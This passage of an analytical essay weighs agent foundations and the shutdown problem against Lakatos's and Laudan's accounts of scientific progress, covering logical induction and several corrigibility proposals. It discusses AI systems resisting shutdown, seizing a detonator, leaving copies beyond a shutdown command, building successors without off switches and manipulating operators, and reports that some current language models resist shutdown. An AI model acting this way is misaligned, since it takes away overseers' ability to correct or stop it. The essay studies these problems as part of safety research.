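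Carnap replied that people rarely need the whole law. An engineer who relies on a law of physics wants to know whether it will hold for the bridge she is building. He therefore proposed using the probability of the law's next instance instead of the probability of the law itself. Lakatos thought the programme went wrong here, because the question had been how well evidence supports scientific theories, and Carnap's answer no longer concerned theories. Carnap's followers then worked on which of infinitely many possible measures to choose, and on why the numbers changed when someone added a word to the language. Lakatos thought these difficulties mattered only to people who had already accepted Carnap's system.

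A later paper, *Lakatos's criticism of Carnapian inductive logic was mistaken*, rejects this verdict. In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built systems of the same general kind in which laws can have a probability above zero, so the programme could return to the problem it had dropped. And if the purpose of inductive logic was always to guide decisions, the probability that the next bridge will hold is a better problem than the probability of the law. Lakatos's verdict depends on his view of the original problem, so anyone who borrows his test also has to defend a view of what that problem was.

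### What to do with a counterexample

Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*, gives a reviewer something more concrete to look at. He published it as four articles in 1963 and 1964, in the form of a classroom dialogue about a formula of Leonhard Euler's. According to the formula, the numbers of corners $V$, edges $E$ and faces $F$ of any solid with flat faces satisfy

$$V - E + F = 2.$$

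A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. The teacher presents a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which begins by removing one face and stretching the rest out flat. The students then offer counterexamples. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

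A mathematician could reply that a hollow cube isn't a proper polyhedron. This saves Euler's formula by changing what "polyhedron" means, and nobody learns anything. Lakatos's characters call the move *monster-barring*.

She could instead add a condition, so that the formula covers only solids without holes or tunnels. The restricted formula is true, but it covers fewer solids, and the condition may exclude some for which the original formula holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it, which has two ring-shaped faces. The formula still holds for this solid, because $16 - 24 + 10 = 2$. Someone who keeps adding conditions may end with the empty statement that the formula holds for every solid for which it holds.

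Or she could go back to the proof and find the step that fails. Cauchy assumed that every polyhedron can be stretched out flat after one face is removed, but a picture frame can't be. Sometimes an exception seems to satisfy every step, and then she has to look for an unstated assumption. Finding it often leads to a better question, which here is what $V - E + F$ equals in general. Later mathematicians found that it equals $2 - 2g$ for a solid with $g$ tunnels, no internal cavities and no ring-shaped faces. The frame has one tunnel, so the formula correctly gives 0.

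Philosophers later tried to extend Lakatos's account of research programmes to mathematics. In 1979, Michael Hallett adopted the mathematician David Hilbert's standard that a theory earns credit by solving existing problems it was not designed to solve. This is close to Zahar's definition of a novel fact, with problems in place of facts. It also makes the test less subjective, because "more interesting" is otherwise a matter of taste. David Corfield argued in 2003 that the core of a mathematical programme usually consists of central ideas and aims that people work out in their definitions, and is only rarely a list of statements. If so, a reviewer shouldn't expect a formal programme to have a hard core like Newton's laws.

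Put together, these ideas give a procedure for formal work:

1. State the original problem as the researchers first put it, in words that an outsider would understand.
2. List the problems they moved on to, with the reason for each move.
3. For each new problem, ask whether someone who cared only about the original would want it solved, and whether anyone outside the programme already wanted it solved.
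4. Look at how the researchers dealt with counterexamples.

### From reliable machines to logical uncertainty

Nobody seems to have applied such a test to the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so the verdicts below are reconstructions.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the original problem as making an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. MIRI called this *highly reliable agent design*. The institute's agenda, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out in 2014, included decision theory and *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

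Work on reliable machines leads to logical uncertainty because a machine that rewrites its own code, or writes a successor, has to judge what a program will do before running it. What a program will do is a mathematical fact, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. A true statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Under the laws of probability, if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. A perfect reasoner would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) described the same difficulty for programs. If someone's probabilities respect all of arithmetic, they assign probability 1 to the correct output of every program that eventually stops.

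Someone who cared only about reliability would have reason to want the problem of logical uncertainty solved, because every real machine has limited time to compute. Outsiders also wanted it solved. The statistician I. J. Good had pointed out the problem by 1950, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a remedy in 1967. So the shift to logical uncertainty passes both tests. The case for it is weaker if advanced AI turns out not to reason explicitly about code, just as programmers today mostly find out what a program does by running it.

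### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial solution. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner that prices a share at 75 cents on day $n$ believes the sentence with probability 75%, and must buy or sell the share at that price.

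A slow *deductive process*, such as a theorem prover, publishes more proved sentences each day, and $D_n$ is the set of sentences it has proved by day $n$. A *trader* is a strategy that looks at the prices each day and places orders $T_n$. The time a trader takes to choose its orders on day $n$ can grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

To decide whether a trader is beating the market, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and that agrees with everything in $D_n$. They call each labelling $W$ a *world* and value the trader's holdings in it. A trader *exploits* the market $P$ if the set of values

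$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(P)\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and stands to gain an unbounded amount. Prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no trader with limited computing power exploits them, and a reasoner with such prices is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. Until the proof appeared, she might lose everything she had spent. After that, each new share would cost 50 cents and be worth a dollar, so her profits would grow without limit. To satisfy the criterion, the market has to raise the price.

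Self-reference is the hard part. The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" has no stable price, because everyone should buy when the price is below 50 cents and the sentence is true, and everyone should sell when the price is 50 cents or more and the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

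The proof that a logical inductor exists combines the traders into one "trading firm". On day $n$ the firm mixes the first $n$ traders, each on a limited budget, and gives less weight to traders later in the list. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the mixture can make almost no money. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, which these prices prevent.

The criterion implies that every price eventually settles down, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high for ever. In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability. If no quick method predicts the far digits of $\pi$, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large $n$. A logical inductor also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that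 philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from good reasoning about mathematics. They built the algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, which are two of these properties, and they prove that ten others follow.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They also prove that no logical inductor can have a computable guarantee of when its prices will be nearly right. If such a guarantee existed, one could test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also watching for a day after the guaranteed date when the price was still too low. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence stays below 1 even in the limit. This would be a general method for deciding what is provable, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no such method exists.

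### What logical induction solved and what it left open

By the standards of *Proofs and Refutations*, "Logical Induction" is very good work. Philosophers had long argued that a rational person's beliefs must obey the laws of probability, because otherwise a clever bookmaker could sell her a set of bets that is sure to lose. Any ordinary reasoner is a counterexample, since a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that she doesn't can take her money, however sensible she is. Insisting that only a reasoner who knows all of logic is rational would be what Lakatos called monster-barring, and it would leave nobody rational. Several people proposed relaxing the laws until someone has proved the relevant implication, but that doesn't settle what to believe before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues found the hidden assumption that the bookmaker could have unlimited computing power. Limiting the bookmaker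 as well led them to a new definition, much as the picture frame, a counterexample to Euler's formula, led to a general account of solids.

The result also bears on a problem related to Carnap's. He asked how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and he assumed a reasoner who could see every logical connection between the two. Logical induction drops that assumption and applies the question to mathematics. A reasoner who has checked a conjecture for a million numbers has evidence for a general law, much as someone who has seen a thousand white swans does. Unlike Carnap's measure, a logical inductor gives every claim that the axioms can't refute a probability above zero in the limit, including claims about all numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this requirement to Carnap himself. But they had to give up a stronger property that Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, by which belief in a true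 general claim approaches certainty as one checks more cases. Earlier work had shown that no computable method can combine it with the other properties they wanted. If a general claim is true but unprovable, the probability a logical inductor gives it does not approach 1.

By Hallett's standard, logical induction is a success because it meets demands that Good, Gaifman and others made decades before MIRI took up the subject. Other researchers have found it useful. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the work on logical uncertainty and discusses how it treats sentences that can never be proved or disproved.

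Whether it helps with building reliable machines is a separate question. Judged against the seventeen properties, the algorithm is not efficient and cannot decide what to think about, so there is no obvious way to direct its effort towards a particular conjecture.

Garrabrant and colleagues also leave open how to reason about logical impossibilities. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly describe what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem is proved, anything follows from its being false. An agent that knows its own program faces the same difficulty with every choice, because it has to consider what would happen if it took each action, but only one action is consistent with what the program does. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that this problem was central to designing agents that decide well. So the 2016 result answered much of the question about belief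 but made little headway on the question about action, which was nearer to the original problem.

### Embedded agency

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI regrouped the agenda in 2019 under the name *embedded agency*. The standard mathematical model places an agent outside its world, connected to it only by fixed channels for observations and actions. A real machine is part of the world it has to model, is smaller than that world, and may change or copy itself. The agenda's problems are how such an agent should make decisions, and how it can represent its world, reason under logical uncertainty, hand work to a successor it can trust, and keep its own parts from working against it.

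In some ways this shift brought the work back towards the original problem. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives the example of an agent that may have started copies of itself on other machines, and a command to shut down the original may not reach them. Whether an agent can hand work to successors and keep its own parts under control is plainly a question about reliability, whereas assigning probabilities to the digits of $\pi$ needs an argument to connect it to reliability.

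Still, embedded agency mostly added to the list of open problems. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes the agenda as "highly speculative" because it tries to make AI risk easier to manage by first making breakthroughs on long-standing puzzles about self-reference. Those puzzles at least predate the agenda, so this isn't Lakatos's worst case, a programme that works only on problems of its own making.

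Decision theory comes closer to that case. Rice and Manheim (2022) write in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* that academic philosophers mostly compare two established theories of rational choice, while MIRI's decision theory work is almost entirely about a third that MIRI researchers proposed. They add that none of the academic disciplines the agenda draws on has embraced or fully evaluated it.

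### Four arguments for the agenda

Rice and Manheim went through published papers and informal discussions to find out what people expected agent foundations to achieve. They found four arguments, which proponents had often conflated.

The most modest argument for the work is that it has useful side benefits. Decision theory, for example, helps people foresee ways in which an AI's reasoning could fail. MIRI researchers more often argued for *deconfusion*. They said that we don't understand what agency is, and that there is little hope of aligning a powerful agent until we understand it better. Proponents compare trying to align one now to trying to send a rocket to the moon before anyone has invented calculus. A more ambitious argument is that the work could produce a theory of rationality precise enough to build an agent from scratch. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, hopes for a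 theory that can also predict how any agent will behave, including one that somebody else trained by methods nobody understands.

Critics answer that even a good theory would be too far removed from any actual machine. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, expects MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise to build further theory on, and he doubts that an imprecise theory would help. Paul Christiano suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy, so a precise theory may not exist. Richard Ngo has argued that studying machine learning also makes people less confused, so agent foundations may not be the best way to reduce confusion. Wei Dai, who has made the modest case for decision theory, had stopped working on it some years earlier, partly because he feared such work would speed up AI more than it helped safety.

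Several of these objections reflect the worry that the work gets no feedback from reality. A theorist with a bad idea about agency may never find out that it is bad, because nobody builds the agent, whereas an engineer with a bad idea about bridges finds out when a bridge falls down.

Defenders have some good replies. Proofs do constrain the research, since Gaifman's property conflicts with computability whatever researchers would prefer, and a proof forced MIRI to give up something it might have wanted. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* argues that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, but AI researchers can't. If the first superintelligent system has to work the first time, researchers can't wait for feedback. Yudkowsky has also argued that the main benefit would come from stating problems crisply and finding the simple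 core of a solution, since the complicated parts would not carry over to real systems.

The rocket comparison supports the defenders' case less than they suppose. By the time anyone built a moon rocket, astronomers had been checking Newton's theory against moons, planets and comets for more than two centuries. Calculus gave people a language, and observations of the sky showed which statements in it were true. Agent foundations has very few observations to test its statements against. Deriving a contradiction can show that a set of demands is impossible to meet, but not that they were the right demands to make of a machine.

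The two sides also disagree about a precedent. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. No computer can run it. Garrabrant and colleagues cite it as an impractical theory that proved useful, because many practical methods also combine predictors and reward the accurate ones. Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cited it against MIRI because the theory didn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Dewey's reading is safer, because a method can resemble a theory even if its inventors didn't need the theory.

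### Agent foundations in 2025 and 2026

MIRI has moved away from this work. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), the institute had become "increasingly pessimistic" that the work would yield significant results in time. This concern is about timing, which Lakatos's test does not assess. A programme can move from good problems to better ones and still be too slow for the people who need the answer.

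Others have kept it going on a small scale. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of an online survey of the field, lists ten papers under agent foundations and four more under *tiling agents*, the problem of how an agent can modify itself without becoming unaligned.

The largest change came in June 2026. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment theory group, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent. Its leader is Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal. Two weeks after the launch, he announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would be renamed Resolution because a formal verification start-up was already called Sequent. The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and they received $160 million in a single grant from Coefficient Giving (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant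 from Coefficient Giving*).

In its launch post, Resolution named agent foundations among the areas it was excited about, but said that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how the largest models learn. The founders' answer to the complaint about feedback is to use theory and experiment together, as two different filters for catching false progress. They expect some of the deep ideas in agent foundations to have more everyday uses on top of present language models. They also remark that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, which is roughly the lesson of *Proofs and Refutations*.

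Resolution's agent foundations team consists of Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Their first projects concern what concepts are, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen says they aim to develop new theory for understanding minds, in the spirit of MIRI's old team. He thinks this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

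"Understanding minds" is a much broader problem than making an agent keep its goals, and arguably a more interesting one. Gillen wants curiosity to drive the research alongside concern about AI risk, because without it researchers easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. Lakatos worried about the opposite drift, in which a team follows its curiosity far from the original problem without noticing. This team will need to check from time to time how far it has gone.

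### How the verdict depends on the original problem

Rice and Manheim's four arguments amount to four versions of the original problem, and the verdict depends on the version. If the aim was to build a reliable agent from a precise theory, the record since 2016 is poor. The best result can't run on a real computer and doesn't choose actions, and it was followed by a longer list of open questions. If the aim was deconfusion, the programme was clearly progressive up to 2016, because researchers now have a workable account of how a limited reasoner can hold beliefs about mathematics and about itself. It is hard to judge from outside whether the work since then has cleared up anything comparable.

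There is hardly any progress to appraise towards Wentworth's aim of predicting arbitrary agents, since nobody has shown that trained neural networks come close to meeting the logical induction criterion. The modest aim of being incidentally useful is so easy to meet that passing Lakatos's test on that basis means little.

The fairest verdict is that logical induction was a progressive shift for the theory of rational belief but has not yet benefited AI safety. That should satisfy a funder of philosophy or mathematics more than a funder of alignment. The verdict on AI safety would change if someone used an idea from agent foundations to predict which way of training a model will fail, and an experiment confirmed the prediction. Resolution has the staff and money to try this. The case for a progressive shift would weaken if the team's next papers mostly repaired difficulties in its own earlier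 definitions and nobody outside the programme found a use for them.

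## Laudan's test: counting problems solved and problems created

Lakatos's test gave several verdicts on agent foundations because the result depends on which problem the reviewer treats as the original one. Laudan's test lets her consider a whole list of problems. In *Progress and Its Problems*, he scored a theory by the problems it solves minus the problems it creates, and he counted conceptual problems as well as experimental ones. The shutdown problem suits this method because researchers wrote down in 2015 what a solution would have to do.

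### Solved problems, anomalies and conceptual problems

Laudan called a question about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall in the regular way they do, an *empirical problem*. The supposed fact behind the question doesn't have to be real, as long as scientists believe it, as Paul Moser explains in *Scientific Rationality and Progress* (1991). A *conceptual problem* belongs to a theory and would vanish if nobody held the theory. The theory may contradict itself, be too vague, or clash with another well-founded belief. On Koertge's reading of Laudan, that belief can be a tested scientific theory, a world-view, a view about method, or even an ethical doctrine.

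Alignment research offers a good example of a clash. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued in 2023 that an AI system would probably avoid shutdown in certain situations unlike those it met in training. They assumed that the system was equally likely to learn any reward function (a way of scoring outcomes) that fitted its training perfectly. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that this assumption conflicts with what researchers know about how models generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never met one. Even if Krakovna and Kramár's mathematics is flawless, Laudan would count this conflict against their theory.

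Laudan sorted empirical problems by which theories have solved them. A problem that a theory solves counts in its favour. A problem that it fails to solve counts against it only if a rival has solved it, and Laudan called only these problems *anomalies*. A problem that no theory has solved counts against none of them. One reason for this rule is that, until someone solves a problem, it is often unclear which field should explain it. When Robert Brown watched tiny particles jittering in water in 1827, nobody could say whether the explanation should come from biology or physics.

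The rule gives an odd result for the shutdown problem. People most want a method that makes a highly capable system accept shutdown and stay useful. Nobody has one, so its absence doesn't count against any proposal.

Laudan gave more weight to problems about basic processes, to problems that a rival has already solved or that have defeated another theory, and to general problems whose solution would also solve a narrower one. He gave an anomaly more weight the larger the gap between prediction and experiment, and the longer the theory fails to deal with it.

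He stated his measure in words. In symbols, if a theory $T$ solves the problems in a set $S$, faces the anomalies in $A$ and has the conceptual problems in $C$, then its problem-solving effectiveness is

$$E(T) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in A} a_j \;-\; \sum_{k \in C} c_k,$$

where $w_i$, $a_j$ and $c_k$ are the weights.

For Laudan, a theory solves a problem if a statement of the problem follows from it, at least approximately, whether or not the theory is true. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to his critics, Laudan (1981) pointed out that scientists still credit Ptolemy with explaining why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, though they think his theory is false. This definition needs some adapting for alignment, because "the agent does not resist shutdown" is a requirement, not an observation to be explained. A natural adaptation is to count a requirement as solved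 if a formalism's definitions imply that an agent built to them would meet it.

### The best tradition and the fastest-improving one

Laudan applied the measure mainly to *research traditions*, families of theories that share assumptions about what the basic entities are and how to study them. His advice about which traditions to accept and which to pursue depends on a tradition's present adequacy, meaning the effectiveness of its latest theories, and its rate of progress, meaning the change in its adequacy over some period.

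Suppose that one tradition has gone from 5 points to 6 in two years and another from −1 to 3. Laudan would accept the first because its score is higher, but work on the second because it is improving faster. He thought that in the sixteenth century it was more reasonable to accept Ptolemy's or Tycho Brahe's astronomy than Copernicus's, but reasonable to work on Copernicus's. Copernicus's later success doesn't show that his theory deserved acceptance from the start. Laudan made the same judgement about Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s.

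Both judgements compare traditions with one another, so one tradition comes out ahead even when all of them are bad. This did little harm in astronomy, where people could live with a poor theory of the planets. But a company that installed a shutdown mechanism because it was the best available might be installing one that doesn't work. For safety purposes, a tradition needs a minimum score as well as a lead to be accepted, and Laudan's rule has no minimum.

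### What a solution would have to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have reasons to resist by default. Experiments have since found that some current language models resist shutdown in some situations. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises their requirements, a corrigible agent

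1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. does not prevent people from pressing the button,
3. does not cause them to press it,
4. makes sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too, and
5. otherwise pursues some ordinary goal.

The third requirement rules out an agent that values being shut down so much that it provokes people into doing it. The fourth rules out an agent that hands its work to a copy with no shutdown button and then obeys its own button.

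Soares and colleagues also gave a looser list of four requirements, which Thorstad sets out. The agent should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes.

### Paying the agent not to care

The oldest proposal predates both lists. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of betrayal. This gives the AI a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person, which for a very intelligent AI would be only slightly harder than misbehaving without the threat. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

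Later versions do this with a bonus. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if people press a button to shut it down, so it has a reason to stop them. The designer adds a bonus of 8 points, which the agent gets only if someone presses the button. The agent then expects 10 points either way.

In general, let $p$ be the probability that someone presses the button after the agent takes action $a$. Let $N(a)$ be the agent's average score in the cases where nobody does, and $S(a)$ its average score in the cases where somebody does. With a bonus of $N(a) - S(a)$, the agent expects

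$$(1-p)\,N(a) + p\,\big[S(a) + N(a) - S(a)\big] = N(a).$$

The probability $p$ has dropped out, so the agent has no reason to raise or lower it. This satisfies the second and third requirements, and the scoring after a press satisfies the first.

The same equation shows why the proposal fails the fourth requirement. An agent that maximises $N(a)$ behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. It has no reason to spare the wire to the button if the wire is in its way, or to give a successor a button if leaving it out would save even a little effort.

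The designer also has to be careful about how she calculates the bonus. Suppose a risky plan brings 20 points half the time and a disaster worth −20 the other half, and people press the button whenever they see the disaster coming. If she bases the bonus only on cases where nobody presses the button, the plan counts as worth 20 points, and the agent prefers it to a safe plan worth 12. She can avoid this by giving the agent the score it would have had without the press each time someone presses the button. The risky plan is then worth 0 on average. But she now has to define what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, which resembles the question about action that logical induction left open.

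Koen Holtman's construction, from 2019 and 2020, belongs to the same tradition. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes it as an extra term in the agent's utility function that cancels the expected impact of a change of goals. Holtman also showed how to give the agent a stronger incentive to preserve its utility function, including the safety term, than it would develop by itself. He developed his proofs alongside a simulation of a toy universe with an agent that maximises utility as well as possible. He left open how a system should fail gracefully in a hostile universe, where something might attack the agent and break its safety features.

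### An agent with no preference about its own shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley began by asking why ordinary agents interfere with a shutdown button. In his 2024 argument, as Thorstad reconstructs it, an agent can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences don't depend on which other options are available, and they are transitive. It prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and it doesn't mind a shift of probability between outcomes it likes equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices, and it cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

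The agent will therefore reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to get by staying on, and reliably cause them to press it if it prefers what it expects to get by being off.

The way out is an agent that has no preference in either direction, but it can't simply be indifferent. If it were indifferent between shutdown and collecting one coin, and also between shutdown and collecting two, then by transitivity it would be indifferent between one coin and two, which would make it useless for collecting coins. Thornley therefore proposed *incomplete preferences*, meaning that the agent doesn't rank some pairs of outcomes at all. Under his principle, "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), the agent ranks two histories only if they last equally long. It prefers two coins in an hour to one coin in an hour, but it doesn't rank an hour with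 one coin against a day with two.

Such an agent shouldn't pay to avoid being shut down. Suppose that people may shut it down at any time, and that it can spend one coin to make an early shutdown less likely. It compares only lives of equal length, and whatever the length, paying leaves it one coin poorer.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents like this, and Thorstad describes their experiments. The agents lived in *gridworlds*, small boards on which they moved one square at a time to collect coins and could step on a button that made the game last longer. The training reward encouraged them to vary the length of their games. One measure, Neutrality, is

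$$-\sum_{l} \Pr(L=l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l),$$

where $L$ is the length of the game. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game nine times out of ten scores about 0.47. The other measure, Usefulness, is the share of the coins it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that they perform much worse than ordinary agents. If a short game is worth 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent that always chooses the long game gets 100. Both can have perfect Usefulness, since each collects all the coins that its chosen length allows. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

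Part of this drawback comes from the second requirement itself, because an agent that never delayed its shutdown would never play the long game. A more awkward problem with the experiment is that an agent that plays the long game half the time also delays its shutdown half the time. The gridworlds show that training can remove an agent's preference for staying on, but they don't yet show that it can produce an agent that leaves the button alone.

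Thorstad's other objection concerns the last of Thornley's six assumptions. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might want to keep working but prefer to stop when people ask, either because the request is a sign of danger or because it cares what they want. The objection limits what we can conclude about catastrophe from the theorem. It is less helpful to someone designing a shutdown mechanism, because people need the mechanism most when the agent's values are wrong. Thorstad finds that argument hasty, since an agent can be far from perfectly aligned without being so indifferent to people that it would ignore an emphatic warning of disaster.

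### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

*Corrigibility Transformation* gives a construction for changing any goal an agent might have. Its main advantage is that it assumes little. The off-switch game, in which a machine unsure of a person's wishes lets her switch it off, assumes that the machine is already trying to satisfy those wishes. A 2016 method for making agents "safely interruptible" requires a model of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal. The new construction works even if the agent knows of its own existence, so it doesn't require the sealed-off agent that Demski and Garrabrant complained about. It still assumes that the agent pursues the goal its designers give it.

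*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single utility function with five, which cover deference to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, truthfulness, having little impact on the world, and the task itself. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower-ranked goal can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. The task reward must have an upper limit, because otherwise a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty. In a later version, Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as an alternative to writing all of human morality into a machine. But a designer still has to express truthfulness and low impact as numbers that the agent can't game, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

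*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) drops the third requirement and proposes an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If such an AI escaped human control, it would turn itself off, and people would learn that it was capable of escaping. But the AI would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, a problem the paper does not consider very serious.

| Proposal | What it achieves | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
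|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference, 2010–15 | The agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press | The designer can calculate the right bonus | Successors, honesty, upkeep of the button |
| Holtman's construction, 2019–20 | The same, and the agent protects its safety term | Nothing in the environment is strong enough to break it | Hostile environments |
| Incomplete preferences, 2024–26 | Training removes the preference for longer games | Results on small boards carry over to larger systems | Loss of performance, successors |
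| Shutdown as the goal, 2024 | An AI that can reach its off switch will use it | The AI really adopts this goal | Manipulation of people |
| Transformed goals, 2025 | A corrigible version of any goal | The agent pursues the goal it receives | Whether the original goal is a good one |
| Five ranked goals, 2025–26 | Safety outranks the task | Designers can measure truthfulness and impact | How to write those measures |

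### Adding up the score

Nobody seems to have scored these proposals by Laudan's method, so the marks below are reconstructions.

If the five requirements have equal weight, utility indifference solves four of them, counting its ordinary work while running as a success. It also has one serious conceptual problem, because its agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so its score is 3. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* faults indifference for failing on successors, which implies that the proof behind the five ranked goals covers them. If it does, that failure becomes an anomaly and the score drops to 2, even though the proposal hasn't changed.

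On the looser list of four, utility indifference clearly meets only the first requirement. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an undated page in an online encyclopedia, gives a third list for what it calls the switch problem. The AI must want to preserve the button and its effect, must not prevent people from pressing it, and must not cause them to press it. Utility indifference meets two of these three requirements. The proposal therefore solves four problems out of five, one out of four or two out of three, depending on which list the reviewer uses.

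The weight given to each problem matters just as much. Suppose proposal A solves three minor problems and creates one, and proposal B solves a single major problem and creates none. With equal weights, A leads 2 to 1, but B leads if the major problem weighs more than twice as much as a minor one.

So the reviewer doesn't need an exact weight, only a decision about whether the major problem matters more than twice as much as a minor one. She can repeat the calculation with every set of weights that sensible people propose, and if the same programme always leads, their disagreement about weights doesn't affect the result.

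In the shutdown case, the best candidate for a major problem is the requirement about successors. An agent that kept itself and everything it builds within people's control would also have to leave its own shutdown button alone, so this problem is more general than the others, and Laudan gave general problems more weight. But his guidelines only rank problems, so they don't settle whether this one should count twice as much as the others or ten times as much. Competent judges have given the requirement not to cause shutdown anything from full weight to none. Thorstad drops it from his version of the problem because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

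### The critics

Koertge asked whether the theory "All snow is pink" solves the problem of what colour snow is. By Laudan's definition it would, since the answer follows from the theory, which doesn't have to be true. Laudan replied that he has to know which problems a theory solves before he can judge how good it is, so counting only solutions from good theories would be circular.

That reply works for snow, because a bad theory of snow will soon lose to its rivals on other questions. It works less well for a list of design requirements. Suppose someone proposes a formalism whose single axiom is that the agent always does what its operators want. If the operators want a corrigible agent, all five requirements follow, and the proposal gets full credit. A reviewer can prevent this only by counting the axiom as a conceptual problem, on the grounds that it is too vague to build anything from.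 Counting solutions is therefore the easy part of judging formal proposals, and most of the work is deciding how much each assumption should count against them.

*Some Problems About Solving Problems* (1981), by the philosopher D. H. Mellor, raises the related difficulty that the quality of a solution has little to do with the importance of the problem. Laudan's formula weights problems by importance but does not measure how good their solutions are. A proof that an idealised agent ignores its button and an experiment on a small board both count as solutions, and the formula gives a reviewer no way to record the difference in quality.

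Moser complained that Laudan's method rewards makeshift repairs, as long as they solve more problems than they cause. The bonus in utility indifference is such a repair. The complaint would be fair in physics, but engineers use makeshift repairs all the time, and one that reliably made an AI accept shutdown would be welcome. Laudan's tolerance of them therefore seems an advantage in alignment. Moser also accused Laudan of circularity. Laudan defined rationality as making progress and progress as finding adequate solutions, but what counts as adequate depends on the standards of rationality of the day. This circularity matters less for theorems, because mathematicians mostly agree on whether a conclusion follows from a set of definitions.

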